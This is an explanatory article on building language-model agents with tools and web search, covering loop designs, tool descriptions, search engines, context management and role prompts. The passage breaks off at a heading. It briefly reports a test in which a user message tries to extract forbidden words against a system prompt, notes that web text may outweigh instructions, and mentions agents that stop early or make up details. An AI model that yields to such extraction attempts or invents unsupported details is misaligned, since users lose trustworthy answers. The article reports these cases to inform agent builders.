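# Language-model agents with tools and web search: building them, testing their reliability and comparing them with bare models

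## What a scaffold adds to a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting billions of numbers (the weights) until the network is good at predicting what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. It produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer depends on the weights, which stay fixed after training, and on the text that comes with the question (the context). The model has no clock, search engine or record of earlier conversations, so anyone who wants it to take account of today's date has to put the date in the context.

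A *bare model* is a language model given only a prompt. Many of the products people use today add a *scaffold*, which is ordinary software around the model that supplies the prompts, carries out the model's requests, such as web searches, manages memory and applies the rule for stopping. The model and the scaffold running together make an *agent*.

"Harness" usually means the same as scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds using data from a public leaderboard, treat "scaffold", "wrapper" and "harness" as synonyms, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an "agent harness (or scaffold)" as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a usage that distinguishes the two, in which the scaffolding is what the model works from, such as its instructions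 and tool descriptions, and the harness is the code that calls the model and determines when to stop. An "evaluation harness" is the software that runs a test and grades the results, and is not part of the agent.

Even a simple scaffold does several jobs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness's work into six jobs: turning outside signals into something the model can read, choosing what enters the context, running the loop, executing actions, storing the state of the task, and checking or restricting what happens. More elaborate designs add model calls for roles such as planner or reviewer.

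### One question, with and without a scaffold

In an invented town called Calder Quay, Ines Falk was mayor for nine years until she resigned in March 2026. The council elected Tomas Reid in April. In December, somebody asks a language model who the mayor is.

Suppose the model's training text ends in 2025. The bare model will probably answer "Ines Falk", in the same confident tone as a correct answer. It could reply that it is unsure, but some models rarely do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download, with training text that ends in June 2024. OpenAI ran them without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The larger model got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong, leaving about 5% unanswered. Both models are fairly small, and OpenAI expects larger ones to store more facts and make up fewer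 answers, but even a larger model's training text can't include the result of an election held after that text ends.

The agent starts from the same weights. Before the question arrives, the scaffold puts a system prompt at the top of the context, with standing instructions, today's date and descriptions of two tools. One tool takes a search query and returns titles, addresses and short excerpts. The other takes an address and returns the text of the page. The model first writes a brief note that officeholders change and the answer needs checking. Then it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to search for "mayor of Calder Quay". The scaffold pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and adds the reply to the context as a *tool result*.

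The results conflict. An undated page on the council's website lists Falk as mayor, while a newspaper headline from March reports a resignation. The model's next call opens the newspaper article, which gives the date of the council's vote but no successor. The model then writes a second query, "Calder Quay council elects mayor April 2026", and the top result names Reid. The model answers without making another tool call, so the scaffold ends the run. If the model had stopped at the council's page, the agent would have given the same wrong answer as the bare model, but with a citation.

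The full record of such a run is its *trajectory*. Researchers write it as a repeating sequence of reasoning, action and observation. Two papers on search agents, *LiteResearcher* (2026) and *DLLM-Searcher* (2026), use nearly the same notation, which comes to three lines:

H₀ = (S, q)

τₙ, aₙ ~ π( · | Hₙ₋₁)

Hₙ = (Hₙ₋₁, τₙ, aₙ, oₙ)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Calder Quay run |
|---|---|---|
| S | the system prompt | instructions, the date, two tool descriptions |
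| q | the user's question | who the mayor is |
| τₙ | the reasoning at step n | at step 1, that officeholders change |
| aₙ | the action at step n, either a tool call or the final answer | a₁ searches, a₂ opens the article, a₃ searches again, a₄ answers |
| oₙ | the observation, meaning the tool result that follows aₙ | o₁ is the conflicting list of results |
| Hₙ | the history after step n | everything so far, in order |
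| π | the policy: the model, treated as a rule that gives every possible continuation a probability | the same weights as the bare model |

The model contributes only the middle line, where it draws some reasoning and an action from a probability distribution that depends on the history so far (the sign ~ means "drawn from"). The same question can therefore produce a different trajectory on the next run. In the last line, the scaffold carries out the action and appends the result. The final answer has no observation after it, so the run above ends at a₄. The formula describes the simplest case, in which the history only grows. Long runs can outgrow the context, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from a team at Alibaba, describes an alternative in which the model sees only the question, a running summary and the most recent step.

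### Everything arrives as text

A model cannot run a search, but it can write a request in a format that the scaffold recognises. The scaffold may then carry out the request, refuse it or fail. In an example from OpenAI's model card, the context contains a system message with the date, a developer's message defining a function called get_current_weather, and a user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs one line of reasoning, then a message addressed to get_weather with the city's name in machine-readable form. The developer never defined a function with that name, so a strict scaffold would have to return an error message instead of a forecast.

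The scaffold adds tool results, such as an excerpt from a newspaper, to the same sequence of tokens as the system prompt and the user's question. The model computes its next words from the whole sequence. Many models also accept images, and a screenshot joins the same context. This arrangement does not guarantee that an instruction from the system prompt or the user will outweigh a sentence from a web page.

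Developers try to train models to prioritize some messages over others. OpenAI labels each message with a role and trains the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicts in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, so a tool result ranks last. In one test, a system message forbade the words "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and a user message was written to extract them anyway. The larger model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, so the ranking is a learned tendency that can fail. The test only set users against the system message, so it does not show how often instructions in a web page would override higher-ranked messages.

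The model's training also influences its answer, sometimes more than the scaffold does. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, examined published logs of gpt-oss-120b working on software problems in a third-party scaffold. The model called a file-editing tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the scaffold had no such tool. Mavrin attributes this to the model having seen apply_patch in training. When Mavrin added the tool, the failures stopped.

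### From WebGPT to built-in search

The main parts of the loop date from 2021, when *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll and quote a passage. These commands were new to GPT-3, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. Each step began with a fresh context containing a written summary of the current state, and at the end the model wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted. The best version produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one ranked highest by a separate model trained to predict human preferences. Judges preferred the selected answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time.

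A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got a similar loop from a model without training it. The prompt gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples that alternated reasoning, action and observation. The model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page or finish. On Fever, a fact-checking test, the loop scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the loop scored lower, with 27.4% against 29.4%.

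Yao and colleagues then read a sample of trajectories by hand to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the tool-free failures in the sample and none of the loop's. But reasoning errors, which included repeating the same step, caused 47% of the loop's failures, compared with 16% without tools. Useless search results caused another 23% of the loop's failures. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, came from a hybrid that fell back on a majority vote among tool-free answers whenever the loop ran out of steps.

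A later critique, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), disputes the original explanation for the method's success. Its experiments on planning tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, found that performance came from the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not from interleaving reasoning with action. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for the loop itself, since developers now train models to run the loop and no longer depend on a few examples.

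*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early step in that direction. The researchers had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible tool calls into ordinary documents. They ran the calls, kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the documents with those calls included. The trained model could use a calculator or search Wikipedia in the middle of a sentence. It could not feed one tool's output into another or reword a failed query. In testing it was also limited to one call per input, so it could not have answered the Calder Quay question, which took three calls.

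Current models learn from whole trajectories. The Tongyi team argues that the training text of general-purpose models contains too little agent behaviour. It therefore adds a stage of training on agent data before the usual final training, followed by reinforcement learning in which the model practises with tools and is rewarded for success. Search has also become a standard feature of providers' products. OpenAI offers it as a request option with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the documented actions are searching, opening a page and finding text in a page, which is close to WebGPT's list. Part of the scaffold then runs on the provider's side, where developers may overlook it.

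### Three things called a bare model

Training models to use tools makes "the bare model" an ambiguous baseline. The phrase can mean a base model that never learned to use tools, a tool-trained model with its tools taken away, or a model that receives retrieved text in its prompt but cannot search for more.

The Toolformer experiments show how much the choice of baseline can change the measured gain from tools. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, plain GPT-J scored 7.5%. A control version, trained further on the same documents without tool calls, scored 9.6%. Toolformer scored 14.8% with its tool calls disabled and 40.4% with a working calculator. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many worked calculations had improved the model's own arithmetic. The gain from adding tools is 32.9 points over the base model, but 25.6 over Toolformer with its calls disabled.

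Taking tools away from a modern model can also distort its results. Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b prompts about exploring a code repository, with no tools defined, and it still tried to call a directory-listing tool in 29.4% of cases. A grader would mark such a reply wrong even if the model could have answered in plain words. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to work with or without tools, provided the system prompt says which applies, so a fair test without tools should state that none are available as well as leaving out their definitions. The rate may well be lower for ordinary factual questions, since prompts about software presumably make tool calls more likely.

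Giving a model retrieved text lets a tester measure reading separately from searching. Microsoft sells something similar as its fastest search mode, in which the model passes the user's question straight to the search tool and answers from the top-ranked sources, without planning multiple steps. In the Calder Quay case, this mode would have found the resignation but probably not the successor. If a tester instead pasted in the last page the agent found, almost any model would answer correctly. A score for this kind of baseline therefore means little unless the tester also reports who or what chose the text.

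### What a tester may be asking

The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know. For example, testing what the model can do alone requires a fixed prompt, no tools, and a statement in the prompt that no tools are available.

To measure what a scaffold adds, a tester compares a model's scores with and without it, using the same weights and the same questions. The gain varies with the benchmark and the reasoning setting. In OpenAI's model card, tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score at medium reasoning from 72.1% to 90.4% on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, but only from 66.0% to 67.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At high reasoning, the AIME gain shrank to 7 percentage points because the model alone already scored 91.7%.

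The remaining question is what the whole system can do, and answering it doesn't require testing the bare model. Customers usually care about this question, and Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. The tester still has to choose a scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the scaffold that people will actually use to predict ordinary performance, and running several and keeping the best result to find the limit of what the system can do. In some of their comparisons, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost.

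## Building the loop, the tools and the search

The agent in the Calder Quay example ran a simple loop, with one model, one growing history and two tools. A builder could instead split the work between several roles. The builder also has to decide how the model calls a tool, what a search returns, and what happens when the text exceeds the context window. Choosing the loop first makes sense because it determines what text each model call receives.

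### One loop or several roles

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three loops on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One was the ReAct loop. The other two add roles, meaning the scaffold calls the same model with different instructions.

| Design | Call | What it receives | Tools | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
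| Single loop | every call | the question and everything so far | all | a tool call or the answer |
| Planner-then-executor | planner, once | the question | none | a detailed plan that restates the required answer format |
| | executor, repeatedly | a fresh prompt with the plan, then its own tool results | all | tool calls, then the answer |
| Planner-actor-rater | planner | the question and any earlier turns by the actor and rater | none | a short list of next steps |
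| | actor | the shared conversation with the latest plan | all | tool calls, then a submitted answer |
| | rater | the shared conversation with the latest answer | only a form for the verdict | "done", or "not done" with a reason |

After a verdict of "not done", the planner revises the plan and the cycle repeats. The actor's prompt includes an instruction to ignore the rater's requests to continue, so the rater's criticism should reach the actor only through the new plan.

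Planning first makes the model consider the whole task before it acts, but the planner hasn't seen any search results. Asked about Calder Quay, it might write "search for the mayor, open the council's website, report the name", and an actor that followed this plan would return Falk. The rater has no search tool, so it could catch the mistake only if a headline about the resignation were already in the conversation. The shared conversation also gets long. In Starace's experiment, 33 attempts failed at some point because the prompt exceeded the model's limit, and 27 of them used the planner-actor-rater design with Claude Haiku 4.5.

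The ranking of the three designs depended on the model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found something similar in programming. They ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds, then repeated the runs unchanged. Swapping the scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, except for particular pairs of model and scaffold. The cost, however, sometimes differed three- or fourfold. A builder with no evidence about a particular model should therefore start with the single loop, and add a planner or rater only if repeated runs show a gain.

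### Describing a tool to the model

The model receives a tool's name, description and parameter schema, but never its code. The schema lists the fields that the tool accepts and their types. The name, description and schema can affect whether the model uses the tool at all.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, studied tools published through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting applications to tools from many independent developers. Among 169 tools named send_email, they found 78 different sets of parameters. They then had five models choose between tools that could all do the job but differed in one respect, rotating the order of the list. In a two-way choice, the models picked a tool whose recipient field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to" only 1% to 10% of the time. When the field was named "receiver", they picked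 the tool 35% to 51% of the time. The models probably rarely chose "recipient_id" because it suggests an internal number, and the user had supplied an email address.

To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of a tool's place in the list, Li and colleagues fitted this model to the choices:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here Y is the position of the chosen tool, xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position i has the version under test and 0 if it has the alternative, β is the effect of that version, and γᵢ is the advantage of position i over the last position. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameter schemas and 1.48 for server names. A typical schema change therefore multiplied the odds of selection by about 46 (e^3.82), and a typical server name change by about 4.4 (e^1.48). Including the unclear effects would make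 both figures smaller.

The models also tended to choose tools with separate fields over tools that grouped them inside one object, and tools whose descriptions explained the parameters. When tools differed only in their names, models often chose the first one listed. In these tests the tools were equally good, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. When a request included a CC recipient that only one tool could accept, all five models chose that tool. So an awkward name is unlikely to cause problems for a builder with a single search tool, but if there are two nearly identical search tools, their order in the list may decide which one runs.

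### Structured calls, parsed text and code

In *native function calling*, the builder passes the tool definitions to the provider separately from the conversation, and the model writes its calls in a format it learned in training, usually JSON, a notation for structured data. The builder can instead put the definitions in the prompt, ask for calls in a specified pattern and extract them from the model's ordinary text. This works with almost any model, but the builder has to handle every malformed call.

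Results are mixed on whether models do better with native tool calls or with tool definitions in the prompt. In *MCPVerse* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.28 with native calls and 35.55 with definitions in the prompt, where it often invented the tool's response instead of waiting for it. Two DeepSeek models lost less than two points in the same setting, which had few tools, but lost 7 and 11 points in a broader one. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports the opposite result, a rise from 69.1% to 87.5% when models chose tools in plain language. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), two small Llama models also did better with definitions in the prompt, while GPT-5 nano needed native calls for tasks that ran over several turns. These differences probably reflect how well each model learned its own format. Native calls are the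 safer default for a large current model, but it is worth testing both methods on a small open model.

A newer option lets the model write a short program that calls the tools. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared this with JSON calls on 309 items from a standard function-calling test. Code did as well or better for 11 of 14 models. The other three, all GPT models, scored 19.7 to 26.9 points lower with code because they wrote the characters that represent a line break instead of an actual line break, which crashed their programs. Code helped most with bulk requests. When a task needed 7 to 48 independent calls, GPT-5 made all of them 96.9% of the time with code and 71.9% with JSON.

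This result is weaker evidence about search than it seems, because the tools in the experiment were dummies that returned their own arguments. When one call depended on the result of another, the model worked out the intermediate value itself and wrote it into the program. A model can calculate the area of a square this way, but it cannot work out what a newspaper reported last week without looking it up. A search agent usually has to read one result before it can write the next query.

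### Deciding when to stop

In the Calder Quay example, any reply without a tool call ended the run. Some scaffolds require a clearer signal, such as a call to a "submit answer" tool or a fixed phrase at the start of the reply, so that a passing remark doesn't end the run. Every scaffold needs a hard limit on steps, tokens or time, and a rule for what happens when a run reaches it.

Agents often stop too early. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) describe an agent that had to list every product in an online shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 products, found no match and concluded that none existed, although the shop stocked more than 200. *DeReAct* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for stopping. A separate component reconstructs the state of the task from what the environment returned, leaving out the model's unverified reasoning. It accepts a final answer only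 if that state shows that the task is complete. This requires extra model calls. For a search agent, the scaffold can run a check that takes less computation, confirming that the answer cites a page the agent retrieved.

### What a search returns

Built-in search runs on the provider's servers and saves the builder from writing most of the code. An external engine takes more work, but the builder can record every result and change engines without changing the model. Neither choice guarantees more accurate answers.

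Provider-run tools can also fail in ways that the builder can't fully repair. Midway through Starace's experiment, Anthropic's page reader began returning an error code that Anthropic's software library did not recognise. The code meant the requested address was no longer in the context, and it appeared in runs where the scaffold had deleted older tool calls to save space. Starace patched the library, but 314 of the 6,255 planned runs still ended in this error.

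In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested how much the choice of external search engine matters. They had GPT-5.4 answer 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for search, and changed only the engine, keeping the same prompt, page reader and limit of ten rounds. A second model, Kimi K2.6, judged whether each result contained enough evidence for the correct answer. One of the researchers checked 180 of its labels and agreed with 94% of the clear cases.

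| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with enough evidence in the search results alone | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Further questions with enough evidence only in an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Median tokens of search results per question | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

The scores are nearly equal, but 100 questions are too few to rule out a true gap of several points. Before the agent opened anything, Brave's results supported the right answer almost twice as often as Firecrawl's, partly because Brave returns much more text. Firecrawl supplied nearly as many supporting results per thousand tokens.

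With each search engine, the agent gave more than 50 wrong answers even though the text it had retrieved contained the correct one. When asked how many times Blake Shelton had won a television talent show between 2015 and 2023, for example, the agent answered nine without opening a page. One excerpt listed the five relevant seasons, but others nearby mentioned his nine lifetime wins.

The engines also led to correct answers on different questions. Only 10 questions were answered correctly with all three engines, while 44 were answered correctly with at least one. Selvam and Ghosh ran each engine once, and a second run with the same engine might also have produced correct answers to a different set of questions, so these counts may not be a reason to combine engines.

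The agent uses the excerpts in the search results to decide which pages to open. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), removing even a 25-token excerpt matched to the query lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three document collections, although the agent made more model calls to compensate. *CORE* (2026) retrieves whole passages to judge their relevance but shows the agent only the best part of each. Its agent was more accurate than two existing research agents in every comparison, and its searches returned far fewer tokens than those of Tongyi DeepResearch. *CORE* also changed how the agent managed its context, so the shorter results may not explain the whole gain. The agent searched fixed collections instead of the live web.

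Allowing more searches doesn't guarantee better answers. In *SAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash searched nearly twice as often as GPT-5 on short factual questions and was less accurate. Since these are different models, the comparison can't show how extra searches would affect either one's accuracy. The right limit depends on the task. Selvam and Ghosh's agent averaged three to four tool calls per question, while *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) allowed up to 400 steps on tests that require long searches for obscure facts.

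### When old results fill the context

Agents become less reliable in long runs, even before the context is full. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng and colleagues kept 15 kinds of office task fixed while increasing the amount of material, such as emails and spreadsheets, in the agent's environment. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material and 34.0% with 128,000. Agents stopped early, forgot instructions and miscopied figures they had read correctly.

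One remedy is to shorten old tool results. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this on 169 software bugs with Qwen3.6, an open model. In the control condition, the history grew, and the run ended when the history filled the context window. In the treatment, the scaffold started shortening results once the prompt reached half the window. It left the four newest results whole and replaced the middle of older ones with a marker. Each time a result's age doubled, the scaffold halved its character limit. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. The scaffold did this by fixed rules, without using a model to summarize, and kept the full text outside the context.

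With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model fixed 43 bugs in the control condition and 72 in the treatment condition. It fixed 76 and 87 with 43,008 tokens, and 102 and 101 with 262,144 tokens. Three other models also fixed more bugs in the treatment condition with the smallest window.

Shortening may not account for the whole gain, because the treatment also included a detector that warned the model when it was repeating itself and safeguards against some faulty commands. The control was also weak, because runs that hit their limit stopped and could not finish. In the smallest window, the treated runs made almost twice as many model calls, so much of the gain probably came from being able to continue. Lewis ran each task only once per condition. Still, the results support shortening when the window is small, and in the widest window the treatment did no visible harm on these tasks.

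In *LOCA-bench*, clearing old tool results helped less than letting the model process results in code, so that only the final output entered the context. At 128,000 tokens of material, three models each completed only one or two more of the 75 tasks with clearing, but seven to ten more with code. The tools returned real data to the model's code, unlike the dummy tools in Patel and colleagues' test.

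More elaborate software can also make an agent perform worse. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which can summarise the history and start *subagents*, extra model loops that work on parts of the task. The score fell from 34.0% to 26.7%, a difference of five or six tasks. This may be because of a problem recorded in the logs: the model started many subagents to collect information about quizzes and assignments but did not give them the tools they needed. The subagents returned nothing useful, so the main agent had to start again with much of its context already used, and it eventually made up some of the details. The test is small, but it is a good reason for builders to leave subagents switched off until they have seen that the model can use them.

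### How many tools to offer

Every tool definition takes up context. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the user asked anything. The effect on accuracy is less clear. In *ToolDreamer* (2025), GPT-4.1 performed about equally well with 10 tools and with 128, but the added tools were random and so easy to rule out. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) summarises studies in which accuracy fell as catalogues grew or as similar tools were added.

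A scaffold can also show the model only a few relevant tools at each step. *TRACER* (2026) showed models 5 tools out of 128, and three of four models then chose the right tool more often than with the full list. On a set of banking tasks, however, two of the models did best when shown every tool.

Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested how a growing scaffold affects an agent that already works. They arranged existing tests of office and software work into 17 sequences, each of which starts with the most commonly used capabilities and adds rarer ones in three to six stages. Some sequences add tools, some add *skills* (written procedures that the agent can look up), and some add specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate to. The old tasks stay the same, and everything needed to solve them remains available. At each stage, a fresh agent attempts the new tasks and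 all the earlier ones.

Agents failed some tasks they had solved with the smaller scaffold. Adding tools reduced success on earlier tasks by up to 5.3%, adding skills by up to 4.0% and adding specialists by up to 34.7%. These are relative changes, and the agent with the 34.7% fall had passed only about 5% of its tasks to begin with, so it lost very few. Ke and colleagues also examined why delegation had failed on the office tasks. The lead agent had stopped calling specialists it had used successfully before more often than it had been distracted by new ones, which was rare.

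Larger catalogues also had benefits. GPT-5 passed 26.0% of the office tasks when it was given only the tools the test's designers had marked as necessary, and 30.2% when it had the full catalogue. Perhaps the extra tools offered useful routes the designers had not considered. Token use rose from 27.2 million to 75.8 million. A higher overall score can therefore hide new failures, so after adding a tool it helps to rerun the old tasks, several times if possible, and compare the results task by task.

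### A small search agent

The following agent answers short factual questions. It borrows much of its design from Selvam and Ghosh, and it has two tools:

```
search_web(query: text)
  Search the web. Returns up to 10 results, each with a
  document_id, title, address, date if known, and excerpt.

fetch_page(document_id: text, part: number)
  Open a page from an earlier search result. Long pages
  come in parts. Use part 1 for the beginning.
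```

The system prompt gives today's date, asks the model to compare the dates of conflicting sources, and specifies the form of the answer: the words "FINAL ANSWER:", a short answer and the document_id of at least one source. The scaffold then works as follows:

1. Send the model the system prompt, the question, the tool definitions and the history.
2. If the model calls a tool, run the call, save the full result and add it to the history. If the call fails, add an error message that explains why.
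3. If the model answers, check the form of the answer and whether the scaffold really returned the cited document. Stop if both are in order. Otherwise tell the model what is missing and continue.
4. Before each new call, measure the history and shorten old results if necessary.
5. On the tenth call, switch the tools off, tell the model that none are available, and ask for a final answer or the words "not found". Stop whatever the reply.

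| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | single | The model sees each result before it chooses the next step, and extra roles help only some models. |
| Call format | native | Large models know this format from training. |
| Tools | two, with separate, plainly named fields | The definitions stay short, and the model has no near-duplicates to choose between. |
| Search results | 10, with excerpts | Excerpts help the model decide which page to open. |
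| Page length | 5,000 tokens per part | One long page can't fill the context. This value is a guess to adjust in testing. |
| Page timeout | 15 seconds | A slow website can't hold up the run. |
| Model calls | 10 | Similar questions took three to four tool calls on average. Long research tasks need far more. |
| Shortening | from half the window, sparing the newest four results | This follows Lewis's rule, which helped in small windows. |
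| Always kept | each result's document_id, title and address | The model can reopen a page after the scaffold has shortened it. |

The scaffold looks up addresses in its own saved list, so shortening the history can't cause the page-reader error that Starace encountered. The model also can't open an address it has made up.

On the Calder Quay question, this agent would use four of its ten model calls if it followed the same path as before. The check in step 3 confirms only that the scaffold retrieved the cited source, so it would also accept "Ines Falk" with a citation to the council's outdated page. The instruction to compare dates should make the agent less likely to give that answer, although the council's page has no date to compare.

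## Writing role prompts

Suppose a builder adds a reviewer to the small search agent, with this prompt: "You are a veteran fact-checker. Compare the dates of the sources behind the answer. The answer goes to the user only if you approve it." The prompt gives the reviewer an identity (veteran fact-checker), a method (comparing dates) and a decision right (approval). The decision right has no effect unless the scaffold holds the answer back until the reviewer approves it.

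Builders usually write these parts together, so they can't tell which part made the agent better or worse. Several experiments from 2026 vary the parts separately.

### Naming an identity

Researchers disagree about whether prompts that begin "You are an expert" help. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported gains from having a model write a description of a suitable expert for each question, but in 2024 Zheng, Pei and Jurgens tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) argues that the effect depends on the task.

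One study tested 12 personas on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The personas ranged from short labels such as "You are a mathematician" to paragraphs of about 150 tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. MT-Bench has 80 two-part requests, and another model marks the replies out of ten. The long personas raised MT-Bench scores in five of eight categories, including gains of 0.65 for extracting information, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning. They lowered scores by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

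One mathematics question was to find the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With no persona, Mistral-7B correctly counted only one of the 36 outcomes as totaling less than 3, which gives 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine such outcomes.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behaviour learned in the later stages of training, such as tone, layout and refusing harmful requests, but interferes with the recall of facts. Not all their results fit this explanation. When they gave Mistral-7B a matching expert persona for each of the eight MT-Bench categories, its score fell in every category, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16. Each category has only ten questions, so a half-point change in a category may be noise.

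The MMLU result is more solid, since all five models in the main comparison lost accuracy, by 1.4 to 22.1 points. The largest loss may come partly from the scoring. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 21.8% on social science questions, which is worse than guessing among four options. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D instead of having it write an answer, so the persona may have affected its choice of letter more than its knowledge of the subject.

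Newer and larger models show a similar trade-off. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real chat logs in which the user had assigned a role, then wrote a second version of each without the role. Both versions contained the same checkable demands, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. With the role, seven of eight models gave answers with more expert depth, as scored by a model using a checklist. The gain was 7.7 points for GPT-5.4 and nearly 20 for each of four Qwen models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing. But every model's score for following the checkable demands fell, by 17 to 30 points. Ji and colleagues also warn that personas lead to more unsupported details, although the score for this changed by less than 2.5 points for every model and improved slightly for GPT-5.4.

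A persona that makes the model worse at following instructions could lead to extra model calls in a scaffold. The small search agent, for example, sends back any answer in the wrong form, and each correction takes another call. The experiment involved no tools, so the loss in following instructions might be larger or smaller in a real agent.

A persona sometimes helps for reasons that have little to do with the identity it describes. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), all ten personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.1 to 12.8 points, but each lowered another model's by five or six. Hu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on MT-Bench, where it averaged 6.51 with no persona and 6.73 with the matching expert for each category. It averaged 6.75 across all 12 personas, suitable or not, so the extra text probably mattered more than the job it described.

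*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) used 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles and found only small overall differences, with the best results in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. A builder whose agent looks up facts therefore has little reason to give it an identity. If tone or depth matters, the builder can ask for it directly in the prompt.

### Giving a role a method or a tool

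A prompt that gives only a job title leaves the model to work out what someone in that job would do. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested whether spelling this out makes a difference. They had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, write programs that learn to predict something from a dataset, such as the star rating of a Yelp review. They then ran the programs and scored the predictions.

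The prompt gave the model either no role or one of four job titles: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. Some versions added an expert's procedure for the task. Others added a tool that described the dataset, including each column's type and how much data was missing, but gave no advice on how to use this information. The table lists F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, for the four classification datasets.

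| Added to the prompt | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
| A procedure | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| A procedure and a title | 64.3–67.0 | 38.8–40.3 | 100 | 94.5–95.0 |
| The dataset tool | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| The dataset tool and a title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |

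The job titles alone changed almost nothing, while the procedure produced large gains on three datasets without a title. Someone who tested only a "data scientist" prompt that included a procedure might credit the title for the improvement.

The tool helped on WiFi, hurt on EU-IT and made little difference on the other two. Orogat and colleagues think it helps when the model doesn't know the data, but not when it has trouble choosing a method. They suggest that the description on EU-IT led the model towards columns it could not use well.

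They ran each version only once, so the spread from 62.0 to 78.6 between job titles on WiFi may be due to chance. The perfect scores on Yelp are also suspicious, because the procedure may have led the programs to use a column that reveals the rating or to test on their training data.

The wording of an instruction can also determine whether a model uses its tool. In a trip-planning test by the same researchers, GPT-4o-mini never called a tool that the prompt presented as optional and produced no valid plan. When the prompt named the tool as the way to get prices, the model called it and completed the task. Claude Opus 5 called the tool in both cases. For the search agent's reviewer, "open the cited page and find its date before you approve the answer" is therefore safer than "you can open pages".

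### Letting a role approve the answer

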